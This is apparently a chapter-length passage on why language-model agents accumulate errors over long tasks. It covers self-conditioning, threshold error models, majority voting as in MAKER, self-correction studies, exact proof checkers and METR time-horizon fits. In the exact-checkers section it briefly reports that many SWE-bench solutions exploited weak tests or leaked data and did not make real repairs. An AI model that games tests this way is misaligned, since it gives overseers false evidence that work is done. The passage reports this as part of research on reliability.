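Language models' tendency to make more errors after earlier ones may come from the same skill that lets them learn from examples in a prompt. Training rewards a model for predicting how a text will continue, and a text full of errors will probably continue with more errors. Suppose a text comes either from a careful writer, who gets 1 percent of answers wrong, or from a careless one, who gets half of them wrong, and that the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the careful writer. If three of the first ten answers are wrong, the odds become about even, and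 the next answer has an estimated 26 percent chance of being wrong. Larger models are better at this kind of inference, so there is no reason to expect scale to remove the problem.

If this explanation is right, hiding earlier errors from the model should help. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, Gemma3-12B did stay accurate for longer. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well, because the checking used up the context and introduced new errors.

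### Whether thinking solves the problem

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text. The chat software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn more or less afresh. Ordinary Gemma3 models asked to reason step by step still made more errors after a history with more errors.

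Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in one reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six.

GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps under the baseline formula, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. These figures are rough because each frontier model got only 20 to 50 trials, which leaves a standard error of six to nine percentage points at an accuracy of 80 percent. A model can also make a long list of numbers easier by adding up parts of it separately. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to split up. Models without reasoning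 couldn't multiply even two matrices, and, as before, reasoning helped a great deal.

Later work makes it doubtful that thinking prevents self-conditioning in general. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Contextual Drag*) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percent, and the new attempts tended to contain structurally similar errors, even when the model had correctly recognized the earlier attempt as wrong. The tasks may explain the difference. In a running sum, a thinking model can add the next number to the last total and ignore everything else. But a failed solution to a harder problem suggests an approach, and the model may follow it again.

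Other studies found related effects outside arithmetic. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edited the earlier part of models' own long answers and found that, as with the running sum, length and earlier errors each hurt performance. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes can mislead models on problems where they were confident at first. This effect varied by model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on a problem with the mistakes in context still correlated with accuracy without them (0.52 and 0.73), while for GPT-4.1 there was hardly any correlation.

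### Losing track of the state

Averages over whole turns don't show which part of a step fails. Serval (2026) scored the parts separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before.

The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Errors in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half of the run to 1.1 percent in the second, but the miss rate didn't rise for codes that came back after 5 or 40 records. Other codes came back only after 150 or 300 records, which could happen only late in a run, so the overall increase doesn't mean the model was getting worse at the same task.

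When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, while the copying and adding hardly changed. Serval also raised the counter by 10 in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding 1 to the wrong number and never corrected it. The exact update rule would also carry this error forward, as in a running sum. When a program put the true count in front of every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

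Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used MD5, a procedure with a more complicated state. MD5 turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by updating four large numbers over 64 rounds. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to call simple software tools 196 times in the right order, pass the four numbers from call to call, and switch their roles after every round. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, so any errors had to come from how the model kept track of the steps and numbers.

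With the better of two hosting services, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. Another 71 runs never produced one, although some of those were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped. The finished runs imply an error rate of about 0.25 percent per call, which is a low estimate given how many runs ended early.

The MD5 runs collapsed unless the model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context. Deleting old reasoning did no harm in the running-sum experiments, and may have helped, but in a running sum the last answer contains the whole state. In MD5 the model also has to know which number currently plays which role, and it works that out in its reasoning. The runs still failed when Pai and Xian moved the same words from the model's reasoning channel to its visible messages, so missing information can't be the full explanation. The model may need its earlier reasoning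 to appear in the same place as it did during training.

### Errors that cross a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula for how accuracy falls with length. It applies to tasks that repeat a simple operation on a small set of symbols, such as adding two long numbers digit by digit. The argument has four parts:

1. At each step, the model should attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. Small errors in its attention let all the irrelevant tokens have a slight influence as well.
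2. These influences add up over the length of the task, c. If they all push the same way, the total error grows in proportion to c. If their directions are random, it grows with √c. In general, the variance of the error in any one direction is σ²c^(2α), with α = 1 in the first case and α = ½ in the second.
3. The model outputs the token closest to its internal result, so a small error changes nothing. The output is wrong only if the error is larger than some threshold, τ.
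4. The whole answer is correct if even the largest error made along the way stays below the threshold.

The third part is the rounding described earlier for networks with discrete states, which Raju and Netrapalli see as an advantage of reasoning in words. Rounding restores an exact token at every step, but unlike in those networks, the noise grows as the context gets longer, because the same faulty attention produces a larger error in a longer context.

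If the error can point in q independent directions and follows a bell curve in each, the accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ(s, y) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. The two parameters, which depend on the model and the prompt, are:

- r = qσ²/τ², the noise rate. The average squared error in a task of length c is rc^(2α) times the squared threshold, so with α = 1 accuracy drops steeply around c = 1/√r.
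- q, the number of error directions, which Raju and Netrapalli interpret as roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly compete with the right one.

For q = 2 and α = 1, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, with r = 0.0001, to a baseline p^c, with p chosen so that the two match at length 100.

| Length, c | Threshold formula | Baseline curve |
|---|---|---|
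| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

The threshold formula stays close to 1 for longer and then drops faster, which looks like a sudden collapse. At very great lengths it falls more slowly than the baseline. When y is small, e^(−t) is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral, so γ(s, y) is about y^s/s. Putting in s = q/2 and y = q/(2rc^(2α)) shows that accuracy shrinks in proportion to

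(c^(−2α))^(q/2) = c^(−αq).

With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length divides the accuracy by four, as the last two rows of the table show. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, which would mean dividing by 16, but the derivation in its appendix gives −αq.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking on. The tasks included the multiplication, dynamic programming and Tower of Hanoi problems from the two disputes. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave the algorithm and asked for the first c moves with ten disks, labeled in a shuffled order so a memorized solution wouldn't help. On the fitted curves, the number of moves at which about 60 percent of answers are fully correct is 34 for DeepSeek-R1, 62 for Flash and 115 for Pro. The same kind of curve fitted nearly every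 task, and a constant error rate per token did not fit well.

The curve also shows how much models had improved since the first dispute. GPT-4 got 59 percent of products of two three-digit numbers right in 2023. The fitted curve gives Gemini 2.5 Pro about the same accuracy when multiplying a four-digit number by an 11-digit number.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths, so no single pair of parameters could describe its accuracy. When the prompt made the model follow one method digit by digit, the results fitted the formula.

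They also tried to reduce the noise by labeling every digit with its position. The prompt turned each number into a polynomial, so the 3 in 345 became 3x². For multiplication, this cut Flash's fitted r from 0.022 to 0.0038 and moved the steep drop from about 7 digits to about 16. Flash with this prompt did better than Pro with the ordinary one. The new prompt also spelled out a different method of multiplying, so it isn't certain that sharper attention caused the improvement.

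The good fits are stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation of it. Fits with α = ½ were as good as fits with α = 1, and Raju and Netrapalli preferred 1 because it gives smaller values of q. Even so, on a task of repeatedly multiplying and adding small numbers, q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 for Pro. The plausible wrong answers are the same for all three models, so q can't simply be the number of such answers.

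### Which baseline assumptions fail

The baseline assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant and that nothing repairs them. Self-conditioning violates the first assumption, but it can't lower the chance of a perfect run, because the model's history contains no mistakes to imitate until it makes its first one. Self-conditioning does lower the average accuracy per turn, so putting that average into p^H greatly underestimates the chance of a perfect run.

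Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of turns before its first mistake and on 20 percent afterwards. Over 100 turns, 37 percent of runs contain no mistakes. The overall error rate is 8 percent. If errors occurred independently at that rate, as the baseline assumes, only about one run in 4,000 would be free of mistakes. Self-conditioning matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a few errors, because it makes further errors more likely after the first.

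Editing the histories so that every earlier answer is correct separates the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. Smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so their error rate rises with length even before a first mistake.

The table sets out what each study implies for the three assumptions. A dash means that the study has little bearing on the point.

| Study | Independent errors | Constant error rate | No repair |
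|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues | Assumed in part of the theory | Assumed in the theory | Doubtful: many right answers followed wrong steps |
| Shojaee and colleagues | – | Doubtful: the first error came sooner with 12 disks than with 10 | False for medium-sized puzzles, where models often found the solution after wrong attempts |
| Sinha and colleagues | False without thinking | False for smaller models | – |
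| Raju and Netrapalli | At least one of these two is false | At least one of these two is false | – |
| Pai and Xian | – | False: seven runs skipped the same eight rounds | – |
| Serval | – | False for repeated codes, though later ones were harder | True for the counter, unless a reminder supplied the right value |

The evidence is most divided on whether models repair their own errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27 percent of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45 percent. The remaining 28 percent ended in a wrong answer. In Serval's runs, by contrast, the model never corrected the counter by itself.

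The two experiments used different models, but a difference between the tasks could explain much of the gap. A model reasoning about a question still has the question in its context and can redo the damaged step. To repair the counter, the model would have had to recount more than a hundred records, and nothing in the latest record suggested that the count was wrong.

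## Detecting and undoing errors during a run

A mistake does less harm if it is caught before later steps build on it. Engineers worked on this problem long before neural networks, because early computers used parts that often failed. The engineers' calculations help explain how a small language model made more than a million correct moves in a row, and why the same technique failed on a puzzle that takes fewer than 200 moves.

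### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, John von Neumann (1952) began with a memory cell that stores a yes or a no. If the cell flips by mistake once in 1,000 cycles on average, its content has only a 57 percent chance of being right after 1,000 cycles. Gács (1986), who continued this work, concluded more generally that stored information decays during a computation unless the machine actively maintains it.

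Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a machine and let another component take the majority of their outputs. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the majority component itself fails with probability ε. The result is then wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If ε is 1 percent and the copies are wrong 20 percent of the time, one vote lowers the error rate to 11.2 percent. Further rounds lower it to 4.4, 1.6 and 1.1 percent. It can't fall below ε, because the last component can always fail. If ε is 1/6 or more, voting adds errors faster than it removes them, and the output drifts toward a coin toss.

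Every round needs three copies of everything before it, so a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10^76 components. Von Neumann designed a system that needs fewer components. It carries each signal on a bundle of parallel lines and restores the bundle after every operation through many small votes. In his example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from components that fail once in 200 operations, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to make only one error every eight hours. Adding 25 percent more lines would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

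The design shuffles the lines between votes to keep their errors independent. Von Neumann warned that without shuffling, a machine could store its own mistakes and keep repeating them. He also called it unrealistic to assume that every component fails at the same constant rate, regardless of what has happened before.

### A model of detection and repair

A similar calculation works for a run of H steps. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, a check detects a wrong step with probability d, and an attempt to repair a detected error succeeds with probability r. The run fails if the check misses an error or the repair doesn't work. The chance of this at any one step is ε(1 − dr), so the chance of finishing is

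(1 − ε(1 − dr))^H.

The table uses ε = 0.01.

| Detection rate, d | Repair rate, r | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 58% | 0.4% | 126 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 83% | 15% | 364 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 90% | 34% | 636 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 98% | 82% | 3,483 |

If the check detects a fraction d of errors and a fraction r of those are repaired, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − dr), so a low value of either rate limits the benefit of raising the other. For example, if the check misses one error in ten, the horizon becomes only about ten times longer even when every detected error is repaired.

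Checking can also do damage. If a review turns a correct step into a wrong one with probability b, the failure rate per step becomes

ε(1 − dr) + (1 − ε)b.

With d and r both at 0.9, reviewing prevents 0.81 failures per 100 steps. If b, the rate of false corrections, is 1 percent, reviewing also causes 0.99 new failures, which makes it worse than no review. Because most steps are already correct, even a low rate of false corrections can introduce more errors than the review fixes.

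### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and all of them were correct. The thinking models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, which wrote out the whole solution in one reply, began to fail at seven or eight disks. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without such training, and worked as follows:

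1. Each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history.
2. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position.
3. A program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. The program collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. That answer supplies the position for the next call.

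The fresh context prevents self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. Because the position is a list of whole numbers, the next call starts from an exact state, as in the networks that round after every step.

To see what voting achieves, suppose each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with j votes for the wrong answer and j + k for the right one. Its probability is

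p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j.

Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k).

Whatever j is, the second probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the first. The wrong answer therefore wins ((1 − p)/p)^k times as often as the right one. Since one of them must win in the end, the failure rate per step is

1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move at any step is about one in 970,000, so the full run of 1,048,575 moves has a 34 percent chance of finishing without an error. With k = 4, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in 96 million, and the chance of an error-free run rises to 99 percent. Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the average number of votes per step from about 3.1 to 4.1.

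The table shows the lead needed for at least a 90 percent chance of completing the whole run.

| Chance that one reply is right, p | Lead needed, k | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.5 or less | none is enough | – |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. At p = 0.99, raising the lead by one allows a run 99 times as long. In the experiment, the model made errors in about one in a thousand replies of normal length, so a lead of 3 was ample if errors were independent.

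Voting on longer pieces of the solution would be far less efficient. If each move has a 99 percent chance of being right, a reply containing 100 moves is entirely correct only 37 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable run grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

Three conditions made this possible. Someone had divided the task into single moves and supplied a strategy that determines each move. A short description of the disks contained all the information needed for the next call. Errors varied enough between samples that no wrong answer was more common than the right one.

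Meyerson and colleagues checked the last condition by running 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. No step went wrong both times. But in the full run, more steps started with two wrong votes than would be expected if errors were independent, especially when the program kept long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding such replies removed some of these shared errors. One step still took 18 votes, because in some replies the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14, rather than disk 2, to be on top.

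*Meyerson's* result also fits a more general theory. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) shows conditions under which cross-checking keeps errors low no matter how deep the task is. The theory matches the result only in structure, because it assumes that local checks are never wrong, and votes can be wrong.

### When samples share a mistake

Voting helped much less with running sums. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B add two numbers per turn and took a majority vote over many parallel answers, using as many tokens as written reasoning would have. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed below a larger model's and far below Gemma3-12B's own accuracy when it reasoned step by step, probably because without reasoning the right total often wasn't the most common answer.

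Adding votes does harm when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that majority voting then approaches certain failure, while it approaches certain success when the right answer is the most likely one. If 40 percent of replies are right and the other 60 percent all give the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by 3 votes picks the right answer 23 percent of the time, and waiting for a lead of 10 lowers that to 2 percent.

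*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where a few such steps ruin the run. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row and have to change places, which takes 195 moves with 13 pieces of each color. The prompt gave the solution strategy, and the model made one move per call, as in MAKER. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, usually because it dropped a piece when copying a long row of identical pieces. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi all have different numbers, which makes them easier to copy.

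The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

| Method | 11 pieces per color | 12 pieces | 13 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per call, voting with a lead of 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

LEAD first collects several independent answers from the model and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the program takes votes from these predictions. A move that is hard at the start of a reply can be easy later in one. On the hardest move for GPT-5.2 with 15 pieces per color, the model was right 50 percent of the time when it started at that move, 74 percent when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

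This suggests that a completely fresh context can remove information that helps the model avoid errors. With 13 pieces, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as plain voting. It can also miss a mistake if all the first answers agree on it. To make such false agreement rarer in the largest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70. They suggest that combining models could also help, since the hard steps mostly differed from model to model.

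Adding voters can't remove errors that they share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains with an unlimited number of voters. For a simple majority, it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ),

where e is each voter's error rate, Φ is the cumulative bell curve and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the votes. With e = 10 percent and ρ = 0.5, the majority is still wrong 3.5 percent of the time. At that rate per step, half of all runs would fail within about 20 steps.

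### Self-correction without outside feedback

Another approach is to ask a model to review its own answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests of 2023 models in which this often failed on reasoning tasks and sometimes lowered accuracy, while reliable outside feedback raised it. The result of running a program counts as outside feedback, but a critique from a second model call doesn't, because that call has almost the same information as the first.

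Judging self-correction requires knowing both how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) treats these as separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured only how often it fixes wrong answers, by having three models solve 500 school mathematics problems and then review the answers they had got wrong.

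| Model | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |

The models' ability to recognize errors was largely separate from their ability to correct them. Claude 3 Haiku rarely judged its answers to be wrong when asked, but it corrected about as many as GPT-3.5 when told to check its work and fix any mistakes. Giving each model its own guess about where the error was lowered the correction rate for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 and raised it for DeepSeek, although the paper's summary says that it hurt all three.

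Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Arithmetic slips, which are easy to find by recalculating, made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's. A larger share of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning about it wrongly. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek's correction rate, 5 of 30 errors, is statistically compatible with the other models' rates.

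A stronger model also has less to gain from reviewing every answer. DeepSeek corrected five answers, so changing about 1 percent of its 470 right answers to wrong ones would have canceled the gain. GPT-3.5 would have had to do the same to almost 14 percent of its 332 right answers to cancel its own gain.

### Training a model to recover

Reinforcement learning can reward successful corrections directly. Methods such as SCoRe and S²R use it to train models to revise their answers, and newer methods use it to train models to correct errors in the middle of a run.

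In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first measured how often an agent recovers from errors without such training. They ran Qwen3-8B on two sets of tasks that require many tool calls and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, mark the errors. About 19.5 percent of steps were wrong, and the agent later recovered from 18.7 percent of those errors. It corrected all its errors in only 14.2 percent of the runs that had any, and in 3.4 percent of such runs on the harder set, τ²-bench.

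One method looks for places where recovery would be useful by comparing attempts at the same task that began identically and ended differently, and by finding loops in which an agent returns to an earlier situation. It then restores the environment to a saved point after the bad decision, gives the agent a hint from a stronger model, and lets it continue. The agent's new actions earn credit if the outcome is better than in the original run.

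Training removes the hint from the text before updating the agent, so the agent learns to recover without one. As in DAgger, the agent practices in states it reached itself. Li and Cai report better average results than earlier methods on both sets of tasks.

In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) train a model to remove doubtful text instead of repairing it later. Their method, E³RL, divides an answer into segments and measures the model's uncertainty about the tokens in each. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the model erases the segment and generates a new one from the same starting point. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.8 percent, compared with 41.4 percent for the best of four other training methods.

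However, the method can only react to uncertainty, so it may erase an unusual but correct step and keep a mistake made with high confidence. Its advantage also shrank to half a percentage point on AIME 2026.

### Keeping intermediate results

Erasing only the segment with the error keeps the work that came before it. If each of 100 steps has a 90 percent chance of being right, only about one complete attempt in 38,000 contains no errors. Checking each step perfectly and retrying only the steps that fail completes the task in about 111 single-step attempts on average.

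With an imperfect check, the run may keep a mistake. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze a procedure that keeps the first result to pass a check and gives up after R rejections at the same step. Let ρ now be the largest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the largest chance that an accepted result is wrong. If the previous results are correct, the next step succeeds with probability at least (1 − ρ^R)(1 − α), so N steps succeed with probability at least

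[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

In the paper's 100-step example, the check rejects half of all attempts, one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, and each step allows up to 12 attempts. The run is guaranteed at least a 95.6 percent chance of success and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. Allowing unlimited attempts would raise the guarantee only to 98 percent, because retries don't help once the check has accepted a wrong result.

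The check also has to be stricter for longer runs. If later steps never repair a mistake, a 100-step run has at least a 95 percent chance of success only when at most about one accepted result in 2,000 is wrong. For a 10,000-step run, the limit is about one in 200,000.

Liu and colleagues also tested eight models on pairs of mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2 percent of the time when told nothing about the first, and 57.2 percent of the time when given an answer to the first. This gain doesn't show that reusing a result helped, because the second problem didn't depend on the first and the prompts gave different instructions.

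A stored result can also be correct but incomplete. In the MD5 runs described earlier, the four numbers were of little use without information about each one's current role. Storing more of the model's reasoning may supply such details, but it may also preserve undetected mistakes.

### Exact checkers

The safest results to reuse are those that an exact checker has accepted. An extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification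 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

If each line had an independent 99 percent chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about 1 in 10^74,000. With an exact check after each line, length was no barrier to trusting the finished proof, and retrying rejected lines would add only about 1 percent to the number of attempts at the same error rate. Writing a proof is harder than this, because a valid line may lead nowhere. But a dead end only wastes work, whereas an undetected false step could invalidate everything that depends on it.

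A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a computer can check a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a theorem about subtraction may not mean what a reader expects.

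Experts can compare the short formal statement of a famous conjecture, and its definitions, with the original problem, however long the proof is. Most software has no complete specification, so programmers rely on tests, which check only some cases. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites evidence that many reported solutions on SWE-bench, the set of software faults used earlier to compare training methods, reflected weak tests or leaked training data instead of real repairs.

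*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that even a good test may reveal a symptom without its cause. An experiment can also make recovery look easier than it is if the agent sees hidden test results that it won't have in real use.

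## What the evidence says about long-running agents

An AI agent can notice and undo a mistake, so its error rate on single steps isn't enough to predict how reliably it will work for a day. Researchers therefore give agents tasks of different lengths and count how many they complete. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but researchers disagree about how fast and why.

### Time horizons

The most widely used measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as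 a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon at 50 percent success, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows. The horizon at 80 percent success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β = 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success on any one of those tasks can be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest.

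Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably the 50 percent horizon, which METR usually puts first.

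More detailed figures exist for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon METR had measured by March 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50 percent horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a review of its own method, METR (2026) showed how much the result depends on the analysis. (Two of the 80 percent figures below follow from percentage changes in that review.)

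| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Standard curve, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Standard curve, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | over 2 h |

In the last row, improving the agent's record on easy tasks oddly shortens its 50 percent horizon. The standard curve assumes near-perfect success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fit, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one.

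The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that treating the human task times as uncertain changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But if those times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between two people, every horizon could be 2.3 times longer or shorter.

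### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. A long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute the task would take a human, the success rate follows the p^H baseline, with minutes in place of steps.

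An agent that completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks should then complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks, about 6 percent of four-hour tasks and 0.4 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon would be 19 minutes at 80 percent success, 9 minutes at 90 percent and 52 seconds at 99 percent.

The model fitted the agents of the time fairly well. It predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within measurement error of the prediction. In the model, halving the hazard rate doubles both horizons, which explains why they had been doubling at the same rate.

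People who attempted the tasks had success rates that didn't fit the model. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, the model predicts 0.4 percent at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the average may combine people of different ability.

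### A hazard rate that falls

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change with task length. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and gave up the constant hazard rate. The Weibull curve can be written as

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate at four hours is 57 percent of the rate at one hour.

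The three curves below all have a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 80% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 36 seconds |

METR's curve also implies a falling hazard rate here. It nearly matches the Weibull curve between one and eight hours, but its 99 percent horizon is 12 times as long. Ord reports a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to the real data. In METR's tests, the two types of curve predicted results about equally well on tasks left out of the fit. The 99 percent horizon, which matters most for work that has to be right, is therefore largely unknown.

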